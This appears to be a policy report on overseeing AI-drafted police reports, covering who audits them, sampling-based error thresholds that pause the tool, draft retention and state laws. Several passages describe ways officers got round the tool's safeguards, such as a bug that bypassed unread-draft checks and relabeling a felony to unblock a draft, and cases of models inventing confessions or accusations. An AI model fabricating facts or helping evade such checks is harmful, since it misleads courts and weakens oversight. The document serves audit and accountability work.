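At least twelve kinds of people could help supervise the system. The powers in the third column are recommendations, and few departments are likely to grant all of them today.

| Who | What they can see | What they should be able to stop | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting officer | The scene, the recording and the draft | Their own report | Wants to finish the shift, and may want the report to justify their actions |
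| Sergeant | One team's reports, and the recordings if there is time | Any report from that team | Depends on the officers and answers for the backlog |
| Trained transcriber or forensic linguist | What a listener can and can't make out in unclear audio | The use of a disputed phrase as a quotation | Usually works for one side |
| Data scientist | Error rates by software version, type of call and group of people | An update that fails testing | May have recommended or built the tool |
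| IT and records staff | Software versions, logs and stored drafts | A product that can't keep or export its records | Need a good relationship with the vendor |
| Police lawyer | Contracts, lawsuits and disclosure duties | A contract, or a sign-off that officers can't truthfully sign | Defends the department, which may prefer not to have embarrassing records |
| Prosecutor | Reports from several agencies, and how they hold up in court | AI-drafted reports in some or all types of cases | Wants cases that are easy to prove |
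| Defense lawyer | The client's account, and the recording once the prosecutor hands it over | Nothing directly, but can ask a judge to reject or discount a report | Owes loyalty to one client, not to the accuracy of the system |
| Internal affairs | Complaints and officers' disciplinary records | An officer's access to the tool | Belongs to the same department, and may find it easier to blame an officer than a product |
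| Union | Members' complaints about workload and unfair flags | Secret use of the tool against members | Represents officers, not the people they write about |
| Civilian oversight board | Public complaints, policies and audit results | Expansion to more serious cases | May depend on politicians who approved the purchase |
| Outside auditor | A random sample of recordings, drafts and signed reports | All new AI drafts, if errors pass an agreed limit | Wants whoever pays to renew the contract |

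The officer and the sergeant can only review individual reports, not audit the system. LSE (2023) describes interviews in which one supervisor reported reviewing 50 to 75 reports a day and approving fewer than 20% at first review. Over an eight-hour shift with no other duties, that allows six to ten minutes per report, too little to watch most recordings. A sergeant who also audited the system would be assessing reports that they or a close colleague had approved.

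Forensic linguists are too expensive for routine work, but a case that depends on a few muffled words needs one. The linguist must be free to conclude that nobody can tell what the speaker said.

Departments easily confuse the jobs of IT staff and data scientists. IT staff can confirm that the software ran, which version it was and who opened the draft, but a system can run normally and still produce false reports. A data scientist can measure how often that happens, but needs an investigator or lawyer to decide which errors matter. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) describes an agency that examined the data behind a vendor's success claims and found a fundamental flaw in the method. A participant concluded that police can't defer on this to someone with no law enforcement background.

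Prosecutors have the most practical power outside the department, because a report they refuse to accept is of little use. Some have refused AI-drafted reports. Their formal control varies. On Just Science, Christian Quinn said that prosecutors in New Jersey drive decisions about police technology, while in most states they have to deal with whatever the police have adopted. Defense lawyers have the strongest motive to look for errors, but they only see cases that lead to charges, and most of those end in a plea. When a defense lawyer does find a false sentence, the department should treat it as a possible fault in the system and check other reports for similar errors.

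Internal affairs should do the same before it punishes anyone. An officer who keeps signing reports with obvious errors probably needs training or discipline. But if 40 officers miss the same error, disciplining them one at a time will mostly teach other officers to hide their mistakes.

In another of the National Policing Institute's examples, a union had scheduled meetings to oppose an agency's AI tools, then stopped coming because members found that the tools eased their workload. A union's support isn't evidence that a tool is accurate, because a tool can make officers' work easier and still misquote suspects.

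### Who has the last word

The British guidance is more developed. *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises each force to appoint a product manager who watches for a decline in performance after the launch. The force should set thresholds that trigger human review, retesting and retraining, and should retest the tool regularly even if it stays within them. The force should also watch for upgrades by the supplier and have a plan for stopping the tool. This guidance almost fully describes the second job, but it contains no numbers, so each force has to decide how many errors are too many.

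The College of Policing's *Appendix 2* has the analyst lead testing, unless the force brings in outside experts, and makes the chief constable responsible for the tool's effectiveness, safety and integrity. For high-risk tools, the College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) strongly encourages an ethics committee with an independent chair, academics and people with policing backgrounds. The committee can only advise the chief constable, who makes the decision.

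There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A chief constable can lose the job over a bad decision and has to keep the force running if the software is switched off, while a committee faces neither problem. But the chief may also have announced the tool and promised the savings. In Birmingham, the safety group's questions didn't stop the false police claims about the Maccabi fans. A chief could keep final responsibility but agree in advance to a limit that automatically stops the tool, which would mean deciding before knowing whose reputation the decision would hurt.

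American guidance is less official. The US Justice Department has funded guidance such as the *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (2025), which introduces the technology to decision-makers. The most detailed US framework covered here, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), comes from the Council on Criminal Justice's nonpartisan task force. It calls for testing by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency, and for a formal reassessment at least once a year. Under the framework, agency leaders approve deployment, and project managers and IT staff recommend whether to continue. Once a year is a sensible minimum for a stable product, but a vendor could replace the language model several times between reviews.

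*Police AI Policies*, a model policy, gives much of the supervision to a "Chief AI Officer", who can be an existing employee. This person advises the leadership, arranges training, answers complaints from people harmed by AI and audits the system's logs every year to check whether staff followed the policy. Logs can show that an officer opened, edited and signed a draft, but not whether the report accurately records what the suspect said. A department could therefore pass the audit without anybody comparing a report with a recording.

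### Advice to chiefs and sergeants

Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told chiefs that adopting AI is "a you issue" and that they shouldn't leave it to their IT staff, according to Police1. He wants lawyers to look at contracts and disclosure, prosecutors to look at evidence, records staff to look at storage, and patrol officers to judge whether the product helps them. He also advises chiefs to meet their prosecutors before they buy anything, and to test the whole process instead of relying on a vendor's demonstration.

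Quinn and Ian Adams both recommended on Just Science that departments run a limited pilot with an impartial evaluator and a measure of success chosen beforehand. Adams would then repeat the evaluation after six months, a year and two years. The agency in his Draft One trial decided not to deploy the tool after seeing no time savings. The quote for Draft One alone was about 11% of the agency's budget after payroll, money that could pay for a good deal of auditing or other needs.

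For sergeants, Dowd (2026), in *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, describes a change from editing reports to authenticating them. Dowd, a retired New Jersey police chief, lists these warning signs:

- An officer's writing suddenly becomes flawless.
- The report contains conclusions such as "the subject was evasive" without the details behind them.
- The story runs too smoothly and conflicts with dispatch times, footage or physical evidence.

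The first sign is weak, because experienced supervisors did no better than chance at recognizing AI-assisted reports in the blind experiment. They didn't know the writers, though, and a sergeant who has read an officer's reports for years may do better. The conflict with dispatch times is much more useful because it relies on a second source. Dowd's suggestion that the sergeant ask the officer to explain the incident aloud also relies on a second source. It can show that the officer can't supply details that appear in the report, which the sergeant couldn't learn by rereading it.

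Sergeants and auditors can easily miss AI tools that their department didn't buy. Police1's *Your officers are already using AI* says that officers, detectives and analysts often start using chatbots without a purchase order or a policy. An audit of Draft One won't cover a narrative that someone wrote with ChatGPT at home. In Britain, PoliceAI planned to open a center in autumn 2026 where forces can share lessons about Microsoft Copilot, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). Sharing those lessons seems wise given the invented West Ham match.

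### What departments actually do

Practice lags well behind the advice. A 2025 study of seven US agencies found that five had adopted an AI report-writing tool, but none of the seven had ongoing training or scheduled accuracy audits. The sample is too small to represent the whole country.

The National Policing Institute's figures come from an April 2026 meeting with senior staff from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast. The institute reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed an AI tool, 61% had a person or committee in charge of AI governance, and 44% had given no AI-specific training. The 83% figure doesn't fit 13 agencies, since 10 of 13 would be 77% and 11 would be 85%. All three percentages fit 18 answers, so some agencies probably answered more than once. Microsoft hosted and helped pay for the meeting. Agencies that send commanders to an AI event are also likely to be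 better prepared than most.

Boulder, Colorado, consulted more widely than most departments seem to. Its police began using Draft One in January 2024 for minor incidents. Chief Stephen Redfearn met with the city's Police Oversight Panel, which reviews misconduct investigations and advises on policy, and separately with community members who worried about bias. He also talked to prosecutors, who said they were impressed with the reports. The department then extended the tool to every type of case, including a sexual assault. After a year's pilot, the department began giving the tool to all sworn officers, according to the COPS Office.

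Redfearn promised monthly audits that would compare reports with body-camera footage. This is the right test, and very few other departments have announced one. But he said the audits would come with the full rollout, after the department had already expanded its use of the system to serious cases. His statement that he had seen no problems therefore seems to rest on ordinary reviews and prosecutors' impressions, and a prosecutor can't tell from a clear, complete-looking report whether it is true. A first-line supervisor would also do the comparison, so the department would be checking its own work. The COPS Office gives no error rate from the audits.

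Oklahoma City's police made a more cautious decision after a similar consultation. They met with the district attorneys of the four counties they cover and with someone from the US Attorney's office. About half liked Draft One, and the others wanted to see how defense lawyers would attack it. The department limited the tool to minor incidents without arrests. Before the launch, it had officers compare their own reports with AI versions. About half the time the AI version needed no changes, and the rest of the time officers filled in missing information. The comparison was useful, but an officer who thinks a draft needs no changes may have missed an error, so the department still needed somebody to check drafts against the recording.

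### Departments with fewer than 25 officers

About three quarters of the more than 18,000 US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A department that size won't have a data scientist, and its chief may also handle routine purchasing.

Besides money, a small department lacks enough reports to measure an error rate. By the rule of three, if it checks 20 reports and finds no material errors, it can only be confident that the true rate is below about 15%. If ten departments with the same software and settings each check 20 reports and find no material errors, the combined limit is about 1.5%. Pooling the results can hide one department's poor microphones or careless officers, so an auditor should still look at where the errors come from.

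Shared regional auditors are probably the best way to supervise the system. They could serve 30 or 40 departments, learn the local dialects and compare departments. They would need stable funding and access to sensitive recordings from every department. If each chief could cancel a subscription after a bad result, the auditors would have a reason to soften their findings. A state grant or a fixed multi-year fee would reduce that pressure.

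Some of the testing can be done centrally. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Justice Department's research arm to develop test methods and apply them to every product and major update, much as a federal standards institute already tests facial recognition. Britain has gone further. According to the National Policing Institute, PoliceAI will publish a register of the tools in use, and every AI model must go through independent testing for accuracy and bias before it is deployed across the 43 forces in England and Wales. A small American department would gain a lot from such a register. But central testing can't show whether officers in one town read their drafts, or how well the software works with the wind noise on their highway.

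Vendors know the most about their products and could spot a fault across hundreds of departments before any single department noticed it. They should have to report such faults and give notice before they change a model. They shouldn't evaluate their own products, because they choose what to measure. Axon's study of report quality, for example, didn't rate accuracy. Adams pointed out on Just Science that agencies usually can't see the instructions a vendor gives the language model or how the model works internally. An auditor should at least be able to read those instructions.

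Building the tools in-house avoids some of this dependence, but it requires staff. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office has a technology team of about 80, and one deputy built a transcription application for interviews over two weekends. Many police departments have less than a third that many employees in total. The office would still need an outsider to test the application, because the person who built it may not be critical enough of it.

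The College of Policing's *Getting started* suggests that forces partner with each other, borrow experts or recruit graduates as interns, which are among the cheaper options. Stanford Law School (2026) considered a federal model for governing AI in criminal justice and now thinks that coordination between federal, state and local governments may be more feasible. For report drafting, a workable division would have the state test products and a regional auditor test how departments use them. A department that can't get either kind of test should avoid using the software for reports on arrests and uses of force, or not use it at all.

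### A monthly audit for a mid-sized department

Here is one plan for a department with 200 officers who sign 2,000 AI-drafted reports a month. All the numbers are illustrative. A real department would first need to measure its own error rate.

At the end of each month, records staff draw 150 AI-drafted reports and 50 handwritten ones at random, and remove anything that reveals which is which. Two civilian auditors share the 200 reports. They work for the city's auditor, not the police chief, and have fixed terms. For each incident, the auditor watches the recording and notes the important facts before reading the signed report, then counts material errors, including omissions. Both auditors independently review 30 of the reports to show how often they agree. A data scientist, whom several departments could share, analyzes the results.

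At 40 minutes per review, the audit takes about 153 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. If the software saved ten minutes on every report, officers would gain 333 hours a month, and the audit would use almost half of that. If the software saves no time, as in Manchester, the audit only adds work, and the department has to decide whether any other benefits justify it.

The handwritten reports provide a fair comparison, because people make errors too. Suppose that the department finds material errors in about 2% of signed reports of both kinds. It could then agree on these limits:

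| Material errors in the 150 AI-drafted reports | What happens | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The department publishes the count and carries on | Nobody needs to |
| 4 to 6 | The data scientist looks for a pattern, such as one shift or one software version | The deputy chief |
| 7 or more | No new AI drafts until the system passes a retest | The city's auditor, and the chief can't overrule it |
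| Any invented confession, threat or use of force | No AI drafts for that type of case, and the prosecutor hears about it the same day | The city's auditor or the prosecutor |

With a true error rate of 2%, the sample would contain seven or more errors in only about 3% of months, so the department would face an unnecessary pause about once every two and a half years. If the rate rose to 6%, the audit would trigger a pause in the first month about 80% of the time. A smaller rise, to 4%, would trigger one in the first month only 39% of the time, although the chance of at least one pause within three months would be about 78%. The middle row would apply in nearly a third of months even if the rate stayed at 2%, so the response to it has to take little staff time. These figures assume that the auditors find every error, but they will miss some.

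A random sample will contain few shootings or serious assaults, so the auditors should review some of those separately every month and keep them out of the main count to avoid distorting it.

The auditors should also compare the original drafts with the recordings to find out what to fix. Suppose they find 12 material errors in the 150 drafts and three of them remain in the signed versions, which means officers caught 75%. A few months later, they find eight errors in the signed reports. If the drafts now contain 32 errors, officers are still catching 75% but the software has become worse, and the department should call the vendor. If the drafts still contain 12, the software hasn't changed, but officers are catching only a third of its errors. They may have become complacent, or a new lieutenant may be pressing them to clear the backlog.

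During a pause, IT staff switch off the drafting function and officers write their own reports, so the department has to keep officers in practice at writing them. The chief can restart the tool after it passes a retest, and sends the results and written reasons to the oversight board and the prosecutor.

A pause does not correct the reports that officers have already signed. Seven errors in 150 reports would suggest about 93 faulty reports among that month's 2,000, but the auditors would have identified only seven of them. Reviewing the other 1,850 would take more than 1,200 hours. The department should start with the reports in cases where someone is in jail.

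## Records and rules that let others check the review

An auditor can compare AI drafts with signed reports only if the department has kept both, and a defense lawyer needs both to trace where a sentence came from. According to Police1, Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told chiefs to be ready for three questions: who wrote the report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the agency can prove how it was created. A court that has only the signed report must rely on the officer's word for all three answers.

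### What to keep

To reconstruct a review later, a department needs seven records:

| Record | Question it answers in court |
|---|---|
| The recording | What did people say and do within range of the camera? |
| The software's original transcript | Did the software mishear a word or give it to the wrong speaker? |
| Anything the officer typed or dictated before the draft | Which facts came from the officer's own memory? |
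| The first draft | Which sentences did the language model write? |
| Each edit, with a name and time | Who changed what, and how long did the review take? |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Which safeguards were on, and could other reports have the same fault? |
| The sign-off | Who vouched for the report, in what words, and when? |

A reviewer needs the transcript, the first draft and the edit log to tell where an error in a signed report came from. Suppose a woman says on the recording that a man "never hit me before", but the signed report states that he had hit her before. If the transcript lacks the word "never", the speech recognition failed. If the transcript has it but the first draft doesn't, the language model dropped it. If the first draft was right, a person made the change, and the edit log shows whether it was the officer or the sergeant. The first two are faults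 for the vendor to fix, while the third could be a crime.

If the department doesn't keep the draft, running the software again may not reproduce it, because a language model can write a different narrative each time and the vendor may have replaced the model since. Recording the version number also helps when someone finds a fault, because the department can then check the other reports from that version instead of every report.

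Timestamps can sometimes prove that a review didn't happen. Most people need about two minutes to read 500 words, so an officer who signed a 500-word draft 40 seconds after it appeared can't have read all of it carefully. A long gap is much weaker evidence that the officer did review the draft, since they may have been on another call.

### The drafts that disappeared

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on police records and the company's manuals and marketing. At the time, the product did not save the first draft or any later version. Officers whose department used another company's records system edited the draft in a browser, pasted it into their report and closed the window, which erased the draft. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that the company designed it this way because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches"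 for customers and prosecutors.

Another Axon manager compared the drafts to those in a word processor, which officers don't have to save either. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of the company's software and the officer. This difference matters because an AI draft may be where an allegation first appeared, while an officer's abandoned sentence mostly shows how the officer arrived at the final wording.

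The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but EFF found no way to export a list of the officers who used the tool or the reports it had drafted. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it put a disclosure on every report. A search for "draft one" found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

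Axon could see more about how its software was used than its customers could. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-drafted reports for a journalist, the company exported the data from its own internal tracking. It also told Frederick about a bug that had, at least three times, let officers get around the safeguards against unread drafts.

*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), an Ars Technica article, includes Axon's reply in full. The company said that an unalterable audit trail had recorded every use of Draft One since its launch, and that reports carried a customizable disclaimer by default. It also said it had recently added exportable usage reports showing how many drafts each officer had generated and submitted. Axon said its handling of drafts followed normal police practice, in which agencies save and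 disclose only the final report.

The new usage reports largely resolve the complaint about lists, but they don't help determine who wrote a given statement. If a log entry shows that an officer used Draft One at 9:14 p.m., a reader still can't tell whether the software or the officer wrote that the suspect made a threat.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's investigation, describes a data program in which a language model compares the draft with the submitted report and summarizes the officer's corrections, additions and deletions. Agencies could withdraw, and no Axon employee would look at their data. The program was meant to make the drafts more accurate, which is also a good reason for a police department to want the same comparison.

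### What Axon has changed since

Draft One can now keep first drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting for this that was planned for release in December 2025 to help agencies comply with new laws. The setting is off by default and available only in the United States, which may be why Essex and Kent were still working with Axon on keeping drafts in June 2026.

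The setting saves the version that the officer sees before inserting it into the report. It doesn't save later edits, so comparing it with the signed report shows what changed but not when, in what order or by whom. It also leaves out the planted errors, which the software adds afterwards. That is sensible, because a lawyer might otherwise mistake a planted error for a hallucination.

A bigger gap in the records arises before the draft exists. The software now suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate answers for the model to work into the narrative. The guide describes these notes to officers as "an informal memo for your eyes only". Axon doesn't store them, and the log shows only that the officer provided some. Suppose the saved draft describes a man reaching for his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. A court with the recording,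 the transcript and the first draft still couldn't tell whether the officer supplied that detail from memory or the model invented it.

According to the guide, an officer can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software asks for a signature. When an administrator creates a new type of user account, its users can by default read transcripts and generate drafts but can't play the recordings. If a department overlooks this setting, officers could sign that they checked a draft against a recording they had no way to play.

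The logs have become more useful, though, because they now record the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest for each draft request. If the software blocks a draft of a felony report and the officer relabels the incident as a misdemeanor and tries again, both attempts appear in the log. An auditor could search for such pairs in minutes.

### The California and Utah laws

In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that at least two states, California and Utah, had laws on AI-written police reports. No other state seems to have passed a comparable law this year.

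California's law, SB 524, has applied since January 1, 2026, and its final text is in the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*. Utah's much shorter law, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect on May 7, 2025.

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A fixed sentence, plus the name of every AI program used | A disclaimer that the report contains AI content |
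| Officer's statement | A signature verifying that the officer reviewed the report and the facts are true | A certification that the author read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the official report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage it used | No requirement |
| Coverage | Reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any report or other police record that generative AI helped create |

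California's law is stronger in every row except the last. Utah's law clearly requires disclosure when an officer types notes into ChatGPT and pastes the answer into a report. The definition in California's law mentions recordings and dictated reports but not typed notes, so a lawyer could argue that the law doesn't apply.

The final California law requires less than a March 2025 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), which would have made agencies keep all drafts and changes. Agencies don't have to record who edited the draft, or keep the transcript or the model version. The law does require them to keep the first draft, which is the most useful single record after the recording. A California department that uses Draft One must turn on the retention setting, because the default would break the law.

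The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill introduced in January, proposed that agencies publish which safeguards their software offers, such as planted errors or a minimum amount of editing. For each safeguard, the agency would have to state whether it requires it, leaves it off or lets employees bypass it. Residents could then learn how their own police have set up the software, which they can't learn from a general promise of human review.

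### What a disclosure leaves out

California requires the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The wording is the same whether the software wrote all 500 words or rearranged one paragraph. Suppose a man says "yeah" several times while an officer talks, only to show that he is listening, and the report states that he agreed he had started the fight. His lawyer can learn from the disclosure that AI was involved, but not whether the model or the officer turned "yeah" into a confession. Commissioner Fenzel had essentially the same difficulty in Maricopa County.

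The disclosure is still useful because the lawyer who reads it knows to ask for the draft, and the department can use it to find its AI-assisted reports. But if the department has erased the draft, the lawyer can only question the officer, who may not remember.

EFF warns that if the AI's draft isn't kept, an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI, and nobody could disprove it. An honest officer who overlooked the AI's mistake would also have no draft to show that the AI made it. Police unions therefore have a reason to support keeping drafts, though the demand has come mainly from civil liberties groups and defense lawyers.

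### Three decisions against AI reports

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, gave that second problem as a main reason for refusing AI-assisted narratives. Their office was the first in the country to announce such a refusal publicly, according to Fair and Just Prosecution. In a September 2024 memo obtained by GeekWire, Daniel Clark, a chief deputy prosecutor, wrote that Draft One kept no drafts and didn't track its error rate, and that some errors were so small that officers would miss them. Officers would then have certified false reports under penalty of perjury, with no way to prove that the errors were oversights rather than lies.

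Clark also mentioned "Brady" consequences, named for a 1963 Supreme Court case. Prosecutors must tell the defense about evidence that damages an officer's credibility, so an officer with a record of false statements may be of little use as a witness for years.

The refusal was still in force in April 2025, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), and there is no public sign that the office has reversed it. Axon's new setting would address the objection about missing drafts if local departments switched it on, but not the objection about small errors.

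Connecticut officials have raised a problem with AI-written reports that a complete archive of drafts would document but not remove. Chief State's Attorney Patrick Griffin imposed a statewide moratorium on using AI to write criminal reports, with the support of the police chiefs' association and the State Police, as Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. Griffin argued that a report also depends on what an officer sees, smells and fears, and that officers would be swearing to "what a computer believes it heard".

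The state's public defenders had proposed a law requiring agencies to keep every draft and officers to sign every page, but the moratorium made it moot. The pause affected few departments, since the chiefs' association believed that fewer than five had explored the tools. New Haven was testing Draft One on minor calls without arrests. A State Police captain told Mahony that the software "is not going to fill in gaps", but the Australian draft about a hidden firearm contradicts that claim. The moratorium is meant to give agencies time to test the software and write rules, and there is no report that Griffin has lifted it.

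The San Diego police banned AI-written reports partly because SB 524 requires every agency to have a policy, even if it doesn't use AI. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), issued on December 31, met that requirement by authorizing no generative AI for reports. On June 11, the San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026) in practice replaced this brief rule with a broader one. The new order covers search warrants and all other official documents, and forbids officers to upload official information to any AI program, including Microsoft Copilot, without the department's explicit permission. Its main reasons are that the programs' answers are unreliable and that personal details of victims or witnesses could end up in answers to other users.

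The second reason is strongest for public chatbots. Products built for police usually come with contracts that limit how the vendor can use the data, and California's law now restricts that use too. The order lets the department approve a tool later, and it exempts surveillance technology with AI components that the city has already approved.

An officer who breaks a ban on AI leaves no disclosure, draft or log. Axios reported that investigators in Seattle looked into a sergeant's use of ChatGPT and Grammarly for internal reports after someone complained. The sergeant acknowledged using AI but denied entering sensitive information. A department with a ban therefore still needs a way to check whether officers are following it, such as logging visits to chatbots from its own computers.

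### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the least important objection to keeping text records. A 10,000-word transcript, a 500-word draft and a log of edits take up about 100 kilobytes in total. A department with 24,000 AI-drafted reports a year would need 2.4 gigabytes to keep all three for each report, roughly the size of an hour or two of body-camera video.

Video is expensive to store, so departments delete most of it after a set period, while they may keep a report for decades. California's law requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report but doesn't set a period for the recording. Once the recording is gone, a lawyer can still see that the model wrote a sentence, but nobody can check whether the sentence was true. Axon gives agencies the option of deleting the draft along with the recording, but warns in its guide against choosing this if they must keep drafts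 for longer. A department should keep the recording for at least as long as a defendant can appeal.

Redaction takes more work. A draft can contain names, addresses and medical details that somebody has to remove before releasing it to the public. If that took ten minutes per draft, a request for 3,000 drafts, roughly the number of reports from Palm Beach County, would take 500 hours. Software could reduce the time by copying the redactions from the signed report wherever the two texts match, so a person would read only the sentences that differ.

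A draft can also contain an invented accusation against a real person. Even if the officer deletes the accusation from the report, it remains in the saved draft, which the department keeps for years. Axon's label marking saved drafts as AI-generated helps, but departments should also limit who can open them. Deleting drafts can be difficult, and according to the guide, a draft made without a recording stays in Axon's evidence system indefinitely. But in Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case deletes the whole original draft unless someone has already downloaded it.

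Each extra document gives prosecutors more to read and defense lawyers more to ask about. If a draft described a blue car and the officer corrected it to green, a lawyer might suggest that the police changed their story. California's law addresses this by providing that a draft is not an officer's statement. The officer may still have to explain the correction, but a claim that the software misheard the officer is easy to check against the transcript and the recording. Axon wanted to spare its customers these "disclosure headaches." Dealing with them takes some staff time, but the extra documents let a court find out which version is right.

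### Measuring how much officers edit

Once a department has both versions, software can count the differences much as researchers count transcription errors. If an officer replaces 8 words in a 400-word draft, deletes 12 and adds 60, the total is 80 changes, or 20% of the draft's length.

As with the 10% minimum in Warren, this percentage says little about how carefully the officer checked the draft. Here are four invented reports, each from a 400-word draft:

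| Report | Share of draft changed | Factual errors in the draft | Errors left in the signed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| C | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1% | 2 | 0 |

The officer in report C rearranged paragraphs and reworded sentences without noticing either error. The officer in report D changed four words, correcting a street name and a speaker. Draft One has an optional setting that requires officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, and it counts moved words as changes. Report C would pass at 20%, but report D would fail even at 10%.

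Sorting the edits into changes of style, added observations and corrections of fact makes report D stand out as the careful one. But reports A and B still look identical, because neither officer changed anything. Report A had a good draft, while report B's officer missed three errors, and only someone who plays the recordings can tell the difference. Even then, report A doesn't prove that its officer checked anything, because signing it unread would have produced the same result.

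Changes in the amount of editing over time are just as ambiguous. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case Draft One Customized Rules* describes plans for the software to learn each agency's preferred style, so that officers have less to edit. If the average share of changed words then fell from 20% to 8%, officers might be making fewer style edits but checking as carefully as before. A stable number of factual corrections would support that explanation. If factual corrections also fell, the department would again need the recordings to find out why.

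Auditors should therefore compare samples of both edited and unedited reports with their recordings. Suppose officers sign 1,000 AI-drafted reports, 400 of them without any changes. Auditors check 60 unedited and 60 edited reports, and find material errors in six of the unedited ones (10%) and three of the edited ones (5%). That suggests about 40 faulty reports among the 400 unedited ones and 30 among the 600 edited ones. The estimate is rough, because with a sample of 60 the true rate among unedited reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. But auditors who looked only at unedited reports, assuming nobody had checked them, would have missed about 30 of the 70 faulty reports.
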